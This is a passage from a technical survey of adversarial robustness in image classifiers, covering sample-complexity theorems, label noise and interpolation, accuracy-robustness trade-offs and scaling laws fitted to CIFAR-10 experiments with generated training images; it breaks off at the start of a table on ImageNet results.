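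The theorem holds on average over all rules, nearly all of which have no pattern. If the true rule were simple, for example that the label equals the third entry, an algorithm that tried simple rules first would find it from a handful of examples. Labels of photographs do have patterns, so the theorem doesn't establish that robust image classification takes an exponential amount of data. It does establish that even when standard accuracy is high and a robust classifier exists, the same data may not be enough to learn one. Prach and Lampert looked for similar faint clues in CIFAR-10, in experiments described later.

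### Coverage in the literal sense

How much data would always be enough? Prach and Lampert answer this for inputs whose entries lie between 0 and 1, assuming that some classifier is perfectly robust at an L-infinity budget of r. They use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. On average it reaches at least 99% robust accuracy at half the budget, r/2, if the number of training examples is at least

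n = 37 × (1/r, rounded up)^d

The proof divides the space of possible inputs into boxes with sides of length r. Inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, because the robust classifier allows a margin of r around each. A training example in the same box as a test input is at most r away, so it must have the same label. If the attacker moves the test input by up to r/2, this example is at most 1.5r away and examples of other classes are at least 1.5r away, so the classifier still gives the right label. It can fail only on a test input whose box contains no training example. With an average of 37 training examples per box, the chance of that is below 1%, however unevenly the inputs are spread.

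Coverage here means the share of test inputs that have a training example in their box. The number of training examples needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with d. At r = 0.1, the formula gives 3,700 examples for inputs with two entries and 370 billion for inputs with ten. For CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255, the number of boxes alone is about 10^4,624.

Real data should need far fewer examples, because only the occupied parts of the space count in the proof, and photographs occupy a tiny fraction of the space. From the distances between CIFAR-10 images, Prach and Lampert estimate that the images vary in about 28 independent directions instead of 3,072. Even so, they calculate that it would take at least 10^31 training images for a test image to typically have a neighbour at an L2 distance of about 1. But that number applies only to a crude method that relies on which images lie close together.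 The CIFAR-10 network that kept 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack was trained on vastly fewer images, so it must have learned something more general.

### When more data hurts

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) proved in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that, in some models, more training data increases an adversarially trained classifier's loss on unaltered test data. Their theorems do not show that robust accuracy falls.

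The simplest case is the Gaussian model with a single entry. Suppose that θ = 1, σ = 2, and adversarial training uses a budget of 1.5. The attacker can then reverse the entry, so it is a non-robust feature. Adversarial training with the linear loss that Min and colleagues use should give the entry a positive weight only if the average of y · x over the training set exceeds 1.5. This happens by luck in 31% of training sets with four examples, but in only 0.6% of those with 100. More data therefore makes the algorithm more likely to discard the feature, which is the right choice under attack, although the feature would have helped on unaltered inputs.

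Min and colleagues also report a "double descent" at budgets slightly below the size of the signal, in which the test loss falls, rises and falls again as the training set grows. The derivation looks mistaken because its formula reverses the weight when the average is smaller than the budget, although a weight of zero would give a lower adversarial training loss. If the average is 0.5 and the budget is 1, a weight of −1 gives a loss of 1.5, while a weight of zero gives a loss of zero. Correcting the weight removes the double descent from this model, but more data still does harm at budgets larger than the signal. Min and colleagues did see a similar rise and fall in simulations that counted errors instead of using the linear loss.

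Their other model does not depend on that formula. Points lie in pairs along a horizontal line, with a point of class +1 just above the line and one of class −1 just below it. At each position the classifier chooses a height and assigns everything above it to class +1. Without any training examples it chooses the line itself and classifies every unaltered point correctly. If the attacker's budget exceeds the distance between the two points of a pair, the classifier can protect a +1 training point only by lowering its boundary past the −1 point opposite, which it then misclassifies. Standard error therefore rises from zero towards 50% as examples accumulate. Robust accuracy also rises from zero towards 50%, because at first the attacker can get every point misclassified and in the end the classifier protects one point of each pair. The classifier loses standard accuracy as it gains robustness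 because the budget is too large for any classifier to protect both points.

### Wrong labels and perfect fits

All the models so far assume correct labels. Large networks can interpolate their training data, fitting every example exactly, including the mislabelled ones, and still do well on new inputs. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) showed in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* how fitting mislabelled examples can create adversarial examples almost everywhere while leaving standard accuracy nearly intact.

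One of their classifiers takes a weighted vote among the training examples closest to an input, and an example's weight grows without limit as its distance shrinks to zero. At a training example's exact position, that example outweighs all the others, so the classifier reproduces its label, even a wrong one. A little further away, the correctly labelled neighbours outweigh a wrongly labelled example, so it causes errors only in a small region around it. With suitable settings, these regions together cover a shrinking share of the inputs as the training set grows, and the classifier approaches the best possible standard accuracy.

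If wrong labels can occur at any point, the regions of error also spread throughout the input space. Belkin and colleagues prove that for any distance, a large enough training set almost certainly leaves every possible input within that distance of an error. Their proof covers the input space with finitely many small balls. Each new training example has some chance of landing in a given ball with a wrong label, so with enough examples, every ball will almost certainly contain or lie very close to a mislabeled example. An interpolating classifier is wrong at all of these examples. A random change to an input will rarely hit such a small region, but an attacker who searches for one can find it nearby. Linear classifiers show a similar gap between random and deliberate changes, but for a different reason.

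Belkin and colleagues do not say how large the training set has to be. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, supply a number. They assume that each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and they measure adversarial risk, the share of inputs that an attacker within the budget can turn into errors. It equals one minus robust accuracy. Their theorem uses the covering number N, the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that together contain all possible inputs. If the number of training examples m satisfies

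m ≥ (8N / η) × ln(2N / q)

then, with probability at least 1 − q, every classifier that interpolates the training set has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4. The theorem holds for any such classifier and any training method.

With N = 100, η = 0.05 and q = 0.05, the formula gives 16,000 × ln 4,000, or about 133,000 examples. In the proof, one of the two classes contains at least half of all inputs, so it will almost certainly supply at least a quarter of the training set, about 33,000 examples. The 100 balls cover this class. If we discard every ball that contains less than 0.5% of the class, the discarded balls together hold less than half of it, so the remaining balls hold at least half.

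A random training example from this class falls into a given remaining ball with probability at least 0.005 and is mislabelled with probability 0.05, so both happen with probability at least 0.00025. The chance that this happens to none of the 33,000 examples is at most about 1 in 4,000, so the chance that any of the remaining balls lacks a mislabelled example is at most 2.5%. The classifier interpolates, so it gives the wrong answer at each of these mislabelled examples. Any two points in a ball of radius ε/2 are at most ε apart, so the attacker can move any input in the ball to the mislabelled example. The vulnerable inputs make up at least half of a class that contains half of the data, or at least a quarter of all inputs.

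Cleaner labels delay the damage but do not prevent it. If 1% of the labels were wrong instead of 5%, the guarantee would begin at about 664,000 examples. More data is harmful here because, at a fixed noise rate, it brings a wrong label close to more inputs, whereas in the Gaussian model it improves robustness. The harm depends on interpolation, so the theorem excludes classifiers that do not fit the wrong labels.

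### How far the label theorem reaches

The covering number is small only for very simple data. For the cube that contains all possible MNIST images, at an L-infinity budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that the theorem would need more than 10^784 examples. An exact count of the balls gives 5^784, about 10^548, which is still far too many to collect. Yet label noise harms the robustness of networks trained on only 50,000 MNIST images, so the theorem can't explain what happens in practice.

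The theorem becomes more useful when part of the data is tightly clustered. A more general version applies to any region of the input space and guarantees an adversarial risk of at least a quarter of that region's share of the data. Suppose 20% of the inputs lie in one small cube with sides as long as the budget. A single ball covers the cube, so with 5% wrong labels and q = 0.05, about 3,000 examples guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 5%, no matter how many entries each input has.

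Photographs might also vary in fewer directions than they have pixels, which would lower the covering number. Paleka and Sanyal tested this idea against earlier measurements on CIFAR-10. Adversarial error was 80% both with 70% wrong labels at a budget of 0.001 and with 10% wrong labels at a budget of 0.004. If the theorem's formula explained this trade-off, the images would have to vary in fewer than two directions, which is far too few for photographs.

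A sharper proof cannot close the gap between theory and measurement without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show this with a case in which wrong labels do almost no harm. The inputs are distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the attacker has an L2 budget below 1/4. The classifier follows the true rule everywhere except exactly at the mislabelled training inputs, where it gives the wrong labels, so it interpolates the training data. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere are nearly always about 1.4 apart, so a new input almost never comes within 1/4 of a training input. The adversarial risk approaches zero as d grows, even with 1.01^d training examples. For d = 3,072, that is about 19 trillion examples, and any fraction of them below 100% could be mislabelled.

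The harm from wrong labels also depends on which inputs they affect. In another construction by Paleka and Sanyal, half of the inputs belong to a few common kinds and half to many rare ones. With 10 common and 10,000 rare kinds, each rare kind accounts for one input in 20,000, so 100 wrong labels among the rare kinds endanger at most 0.5% of inputs. If the 100 wrong labels were instead spread evenly over the data, about 50 would fall among the common kinds, where each can endanger many more inputs. Paleka and Sanyal argue that human labelling errors fall mostly on unusual images, which would make them less harmful than random errors at the same rate.

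The classifier in the sphere example confines each error to a single point, but nothing suggests that networks do the same when they fit wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate the difference with inputs that all lie on a line in a plane. One classifier is wrong only at the mislabelled points, while another is also wrong across a wide strip just above each of them. The two have almost the same standard accuracy, but an attacker can push inputs off the line and into the second classifier's strips, so a few wrong labels can make a large share of inputs vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that neural networks also fit wrong labels in a way that makes many other inputs vulnerable. For networks with one hidden layer, they expect the number of examples that guarantees vulnerability to grow only as a power of d and of the network's width, instead of exponentially, but they do not prove it.

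## Proofs about the number and strength of features

In the Gaussian model, enough correctly labelled data makes a classifier robust to moderate perturbations. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data for which no number of examples is enough, because an attacker can reverse the features that carry most of the information about the label.

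### One strong feature and many weak ones

In this model, as in the Gaussian one, a coin toss determines the label y. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean η · y and variance 1. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 50.8% of the time, so by itself it barely helps predict the label.

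The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.02 · y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so it has the wrong sign only when noise moves it more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction. A classifier that follows the sign of the average is right 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.04 can shift each weak feature by that amount against the label, which turns its mean into −0.02 · y. The weak features then look exactly as if they came from the other class, and their average gives the right label only 2.3% of the time. The attacker can move the strong feature only from 1 to 0.96, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time.

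Changing the number of weak features, with the mean of each still at 0.02, gives these accuracies for the average:

| Weak features | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.04 | Robust accuracy at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 69.1% |
| 10,000 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 84.1% |
| 40,000 | 99.997% | 0.003% | 97.7% |

With an attack budget of 0.04, each added feature raises accuracy on unaltered inputs but lowers it under attack. With a budget of 0.01, the attacker can only halve each feature's mean, and adding features raises accuracy in both cases. A weak feature therefore lowers accuracy under attack only when the budget exceeds the feature's mean, which is when the feature becomes non-robust.

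A classifier can also combine the strong feature with the weak ones. The combination that does best on unaltered inputs reaches 99.2% standard accuracy, but its robust accuracy at 0.04 is only about 10%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier for this data faces a similar trade-off. If its standard error is e, its robust accuracy at a budget of 2η or more is at most

p / (1 − p) × e

With p = 0.95, this bound is 19e, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%.

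The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the strong feature points to one class and the weak features point to the other. This happens on about 5% of unaltered inputs, where the strong feature is wrong and the classifier should follow the weak ones. After the attack, it happens on about 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is right and the classifier should follow it. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases. If it follows the strong feature on a tenth of such inputs, it gains about 9.5 points of robust accuracy and loses about 0.5 points of standard accuracy.

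Nothing in ordinary training favors giving up standard accuracy for robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a type of linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d), ordinary training gives over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, so both accuracies equal p.

Their measurements on real images show a similar loss of standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell from 92.2% with ordinary training to 89.6% with adversarial training at a budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. On MNIST, however, adversarial training at 0.1 did not reduce standard accuracy (99.4% against 99.3%), and with few training examples it even raised it. The model predicts the loss on CIFAR-10 if the images contain many weak, non-robust features, but a shortage of training images could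 also contribute.

### Larger images

If every pixel can carry a weak feature, larger images might be easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove that they are, at least for networks that have not yet been through training. A small attack within an L-infinity budget of ε raises the loss by about

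ε × (sum of the absolute values of the gradient, over all d inputs)

Engineers normally start training a network with d inputs from random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√d, which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady strength. Each input's share of the gradient then also shrinks as 1/√d. But the effects of all d inputs add up, as in the linear example, so the total effect grows as d × 1/√d = √d. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 64 times as many values as one of 32 by 32, so the same budget has about eight times the effect.

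The proof assumes that the weights average zero and are uncorrelated, and that each unit switches off half of its inputs regardless of the weights. It covers many network architectures, but not those with connections that skip layers. Training breaks the assumptions about the weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the result on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel into a block, and trained a network with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the gradients still grew roughly as √d and the networks became more vulnerable, while standard accuracy stayed the same. Adversarial training weakened this effect and, when strong enough, removed it.

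Copying pixels adds no information about the label, so the extra vulnerability must come from the network. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a matching result for enlarged MNIST digits. If each pixel becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, the L2 budget needed to defeat every possible classifier and the L2 length of the image both grow by exactly a factor of b. A classifier can first average each block back into one pixel, which divides the L2 size of any attack by at least b, so the enlarged task is no harder than the original.

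Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that higher resolution should help robustness because it shows more detail. They tested this on about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 classes. Adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness much better on the original 256-pixel pictures than on shrunken copies. The number of input values therefore doesn't predict robustness well unless one also knows what the added values contain.

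### High-dimensional geometry

The result for enlarged digits compares the limits at two image sizes but doesn't give either limit. Shafahi and colleagues also prove that for some kinds of data, every classifier is vulnerable, no matter how much data it is trained on.

Suppose that the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Any classifier with two or more classes must assign at least one class to half of the sphere or less. For inputs of that class, the rest of the sphere is a region of error, and it covers at least half of the surface. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how large a region's border must be, shows that among all regions of this size, a half-sphere has the fewest points within a distance ε of it. Even for a half-sphere, the share of the surface that lies further away than ε is at most

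√(π/8) × e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, this is 1.3%. If the class fills half of the sphere evenly, at most 2.7% of its inputs are both correctly classified and safe from a move of 0.05. Such a move is much smaller than the typical distance between two random points. In high dimensions, nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to any boundary that cuts the sphere in half, whatever its shape.

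Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube instead. There, for an L2 budget of ε, the share of a class that can be safe is at most

U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class, compared with an even spread over all possible images. At the common L2 budget of 0.5 the formula gives 0.066 × U, so it guarantees no adversarial examples at all once U exceeds about 15. Real classes exceed that by a huge margin. If the images of a class filled a smaller cube with sides half as long, U would be 2^3,072 for an image of CIFAR-10's size, and the guarantee would begin only at an L2 budget of about 18. At the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, this form of the theorem guarantees nothing even when U is 1.

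Shafahi and colleagues say that such concentrated data is one way to escape their theorems, and photographs are concentrated because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. (In the survey by Xiong and colleagues, "concentration" instead means how fast a region of errors grows as its boundary moves outward, so high concentration there is bad for robustness.) *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, in its 2019 text, adds the objection that natural pictures of a class may be a tiny fraction of everything a network assigns to that class. If these pictures lie deep inside the class's region, it doesn't matter that most of the region is close to the boundary.

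The geometry may still explain some differences between datasets. Shafahi and colleagues compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Networks for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, which the researchers attribute to CIFAR-10's more varied and less concentrated images. But the datasets differ in other ways, such as how much rounding the pixel values helps.

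### Well-separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, respond to both the geometric argument and the trade-off of Tsipras and colleagues. They measured the L-infinity distance between each training image and the nearest training image of another class. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212, almost seven times the usual budget. In a dataset of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094, three times the budget, after they removed three faulty examples out of 73,257.

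If any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has both perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at budget r. This classifier assigns an input to the class with the closest member, and an input that an attacker moves by less than r is still closest to its own class. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy, and that it is not inherent in these image datasets. The robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on new ones, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods.

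The proof depends on the distances between all possible inputs of each class, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only a sample. This matters greatly in high dimensions. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features each. Random noise alone would almost certainly make every pair of inputs from different classes differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. That is a hundred times the budget of 0.04, yet no classifier for this data can avoid the trade-off. Photographs are much less noisy than these inputs, so Yang and colleagues may still be right about them, but distances between sampled images can't prove it. Even if a robust classifier exists, the data may not be enough to learn it, as the "No Free Robustness" theorem showed.

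### Smooth fits and label noise

Yang and colleagues' proof also doesn't establish how large a network has to be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on that size for networks that fit noisy labels smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most a function's output can change per unit of L2 distance. If a network outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and L is 2, an attacker has to move an input by at least 0.5 to change the output from +1 to 0.

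For n training examples with d input values each, and a network with k parameters, their law is roughly

L ≥ constant × √(n × d / k)

A network can fit n training labels with about n parameters, but its Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast its output can change with its input, is then at least of order √d, where d is the number of input values. To keep L at a moderate constant, the number of parameters k has to grow in proportion to n × d. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, n × d is about 154 million. This is only a rough scale, because the law leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

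The proof again relies on isoperimetry, here the assumption that a smooth function of many inputs gives nearly the same output almost everywhere. Suppose that the labels are coin tosses, and take one fixed function. Since its output barely varies, it can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. At least one of these values has a probability of only about e^(−d/L²). Roughly half of the n examples need that value, so the function fits them all with a probability of about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. A network with k parameters can represent about e^k noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

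e^(k − nd/L²)

which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/k.

Real labels are not purely random, but the law requires some randomness in them that the inputs don't explain, and it applies only to networks whose training error is below this noise level. Without noise, the correct rule might be smooth and simple enough for a small network to represent. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could also avoid the bound. The theorem on interpolation and label noise has the same limitation.

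The law doesn't establish that a small network has low robust accuracy, because L is the steepest slope anywhere, and a function can fit all the data with a very small average slope. A low L doesn't guarantee good classification either. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth fit with n × (d + 1) parameters by placing a rounded bump at each training example. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, as in their example, nearly every new input falls outside all the bumps and gets an output of zero.

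Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless compare the law with real networks, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". In the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law suggests 1 to 10 million parameters if the digits vary in 15 to 150 independent directions. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke suggest at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. This forecast depends heavily on its inputs. They count 14 million images, although the usual training set has 1.28 million, and they assume that the images vary in a few thousand directions. If the images vary in only about 40 directions, an estimate they cite elsewhere, 14 million images would require only about 560 million parameters.

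*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to networks with several outputs, such as image classifiers, and to training examples that are not independent, but the law still depends on noise.

### Adding strong features

In all of these results, robustness depends on more than how many features the inputs have. The model of Tsipras and colleagues can also be used to calculate the effect of adding strong features. Suppose an input has three strong features, each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote among them is right 99.3% of the time. At a budget of 0.04 the attacker can't reverse any of them, so robust accuracy is also 99.3%. If the three features were copies of one another, they would all be wrong together, and standard and robust accuracy would both stay at 95%.

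The strong features also help a classifier that uses all the available features. The table gives the accuracies of the classifier that does best on unaltered inputs, when the weak features again have a mean of 0.02.

| Strong features | Weak features | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 99.2% | 10% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 51% |
| 3 | 40,000 | over 99.99% | 0.2% |
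| 3 | 0 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Adding two strong features raises robust accuracy from 10% to 51% without adversarial training, because the weak features no longer outweigh the strong ones so easily. Quadrupling the number of weak features then removes the gain, although standard accuracy rises again. Strong features with independent errors can make a classifier more robust. Adding many weak features makes it more accurate on unaltered inputs but gives an attacker more features to manipulate.

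## Experiments that change the amount and quality of training images

The sample-complexity theorems prove that robustness can require more data than accuracy does, but they don't give a number for photographs. Prach and Lampert looked for one by training networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, MNIST and CIFAR-100. An epoch, or pass through the images, is shorter when the training set is smaller, so they raised the number of epochs to keep the amount of computation the same. A network with a tenth of the images went through them ten times as often.

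Their networks are easy to certify because no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If an attacker moves an image by an L2 distance of ε, the list of class scores moves by at most ε, and the lead of one class over another shrinks by at most √2 × ε. At their budget of ε = 36/255, or about 0.14, a correct classification is certain to survive if the right class leads by more than 0.2.

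Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy, and a network trained on all 50,000 images reached about 62%. At that rate, reaching 90% would take about 2.4 million images, but the rate probably would not hold, because the results on the three datasets together suggest an S-shaped curve. On CIFAR-100 the first extra images hardly helped, and on MNIST the gains shrank as accuracy approached 100%.

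Training for longer on the same images also helped, but much less, and the gains shrank as training continued. The type of network made little difference. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, normally classify images much better than plain networks without this structure, but after enough training the two reached similar certified robust accuracy.

Prach and Lampert suggest why each doubling of the training set brings a similar gain. In their explanation, a new training image helps with a given test image only if it becomes one of that image's nearest neighbours. The chance of this for the nth training image is proportional to 1/n, so going from 25,000 to 50,000 images should produce about as many improvements as going from 5,000 to 10,000. On this account, extra images help by adding coverage in the gaps between earlier ones. Subsampling changes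 the number of images and their coverage together, so it can't show which of the two matters.

The networks were large enough for the data they had. Prach and Lampert trained some for 3,000 epochs without the usual random cropping and flipping of images, and one had almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training images even at an L2 budget of 1, seven times the usual one. It did much worse on the test images. The restricted layers did not prevent high standard accuracy either. With one setting of the loss, a single architecture reached 93.2% standard accuracy but no certified robust accuracy, and with another it reached 76.8% standard accuracy and 61.7% certified robust accuracy. The networks could fit the training images robustly and generalise well without robustness, but they could not generalise robustly.

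These figures are lower bounds at a small L2 budget. Some of the gain from extra data may come from images that were already robust but that the proof could not cover before because their margins were too narrow.

### Unlabelled and generated images

CIFAR-10 has no spare labelled photographs, so researchers who wanted more had to find or make them. In 2019 Yair Carmon and co-workers added unlabelled photographs and labelled them with an ordinarily trained network. Such a network is easy to attack, but these photographs had not been altered to fool it, so most of its labels should be right. Training on the enlarged set produced the CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein singled out, which had 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

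In 2021 Sven Gowal and co-workers generated training images with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. The number of new images it can produce is limited only by computing power. In 2023 Wang, Pang and colleagues, in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model that needed only about 20 steps and produced images with a lower FID. Codesota's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, a listing of leaderboard results from April 2026, lists robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 as 66.11% for the network of Gowal and co-workers and 70.69% for a network of the same depth and width by Wang, Pang and colleagues.

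This history suggests that better images help, but each team also changed other parts of the training. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues changed only the share of generated images in the training mix and kept the network, the number of epochs and the attack the same. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches to compare. The table gives accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255 and the attack success rate, calculated from the two accuracies.

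| Share of generated images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% | 26% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% | 30% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% | 27% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% | 24% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% | 22% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% | 22% |

The network trained only on generated images was almost 17 points more accurate under attack than the one trained only on real photographs. Both networks processed about 50 million images during training, because an epoch in this research usually means 50,000 images whatever their source. Each photograph was used about a thousand times, while each generated image was used about once.

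Most of the improvement comes from higher accuracy on unaltered images. Even if the attack success rate had stayed at 26%, accuracy under attack would have risen to about 70%. Vision transformers also overfit small training sets badly, so the gain for a convolutional network would probably be smaller.

The usual CIFAR-10 generators learn from the same 50,000 training photographs as the classifier, which is why RobustBench does not list their output as extra data. Whatever a classifier learns from generated images must come from those photographs or from assumptions about images built into the generator's design. The 17-point difference therefore shows that adversarial training made poor use of the photographs when it simply repeated them, not that 50,000 photographs contain too little information for 74% accuracy under attack.

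Outside information can also enter through the model used to filter generated images. Prach and Lampert cite a network with 78.1% certified robust accuracy at their L2 budget, whose training data included a million added generated images filtered with a model trained on 940 million images. When Prach and Lampert added up to a million generated images to their own training, accuracy kept rising, but the gains eventually shrank for networks of a fixed size. Computation grew along with the data in these experiments, so they don't separate the effects of the two.

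### A formula for quantity and quality

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied network size, number of images and image quality over more than 200 training runs. They trained eight convolutional networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on images from three kinds of generator at seven settings. They made some images deliberately worse by stopping one generator, EDM, after fewer steps. They trained each network on 5 to 100 million images (at most 30 million from three of the settings), and used nearly all of them only once.

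They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss that more images would remove, with β in the same role. E′ is what remains when both N and D are unlimited. Image quality enters through B′ and E′:

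B′ = B × (1 + FID)^v

E′ = E × (1 + FID)^u

Perfect images have an FID of 0, so B′ = B and E′ = E. The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23, E = 0.48, u = 0.16 and v = −0.28. Because u is positive, worse images raise the part of the loss that no amount of data can remove, and because v is negative, they shrink the part that more data can remove.

Bartoldson and colleagues turn a loss into an accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

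accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

For the largest network, trained on 100 million of the best images, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. They add up to 0.73, which corresponds to 71% accuracy. With 5 million of the same images, the predicted accuracy is 63%. The twentyfold increase in data therefore raises predicted accuracy by about 8 points, or just under 2 points per doubling. With images at an FID of 14.26, the same increase adds only about 5 points.

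The table lists the seven settings and a reference row for perfect images. The last column is the accuracy that the formula gives for an unlimited network and unlimited data.

| Generator | Steps | FID | Predicted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | (formula fits poorly) |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 70% |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 76% |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 82% |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 83% |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 83% |
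| DG | 20 | 1.65 | 84% |
| Perfect images | | 0 | 90% |

Accuracy here is measured under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to give figures about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula without two of the settings, EDM with six steps and PFGM++, and it accurately predicted the losses for both. This is good evidence that image quality affects robustness within the range they tested.

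The FID, the experiment's measure of image quality, compares the average and spread of features that a standard image network extracts from the real and the generated images. A generator scores badly if its pictures are blurred, but also if they are sharp and too much alike. A lower FID can therefore mean more realistic images, better coverage or both, and the experiment did not vary these separately. Each network also saw its images only once, so the number of images, D, measures the length of training as well as the variety of the data. Prach and Lampert's subsampling separates these two effects, although on a much smaller scale.

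Training takes roughly 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the formula can be used to find the best N and D for a fixed amount of computation. With good images, both should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the 267-million-parameter network of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large and was trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their best network had 366 million parameters and reached 73.71%, with 93.68% standard accuracy. Its training took over 10^21 operations and used 300 million different generated images, with one CIFAR-10 photograph mixed in for every seven of them.

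Reaching human accuracy, estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations even with unlimited perfect images. 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do this. According to the formula, the best use of that computation would be to train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images.

These last figures may be unreliable, because 10^30 is about a billion times the computation used to train the best network.

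Small errors in the fitted constants matter a great deal at that distance. A second formula, which Bartoldson and colleagues designed to cover the worst generator as well, gives a final loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48 and lowers the ceiling from 90% to about 87%. Both formulas also describe only one family of networks under one training method.

### Current records

At a 2025 conference, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 95.76% standard accuracy. This appears to be the highest published figure at that perturbation size, though they measured it themselves. Codesota's listing omits both this network and the 73.71% one, and still has 71.07% at the top.

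Wu, Song and colleagues achieved this record using the 50 million images that Wang, Pang and colleagues had generated, a sixth as many as the 73.71% network used. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000. A larger one reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and produced the record after 10,000. Model size and computation thus added 3.7 points with the images unchanged, which suggests that the amount of data is not always the main limit. Prach and Lampert found that extra computation adds little, but they used 50,000 photographs, and longer training may help more with 50 million images.

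In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used real pictures from the web in their ImageNet experiments. These pictures have captions instead of class labels, so the researchers took an existing text network that turns a caption into a list of numbers, and trained the image network to produce a matching list even when the image was under attack. To save computation, they trained mostly on small pictures with a one-step attack, then finished with a short period of full-size pictures and stronger attacks. The table gives some results for this method, called AdvXL, under a 20-step PGD attack. Every run includes the usual ImageNet training set of 1.28 million photographs.

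| Network | Added images | Images processed in the first stage | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
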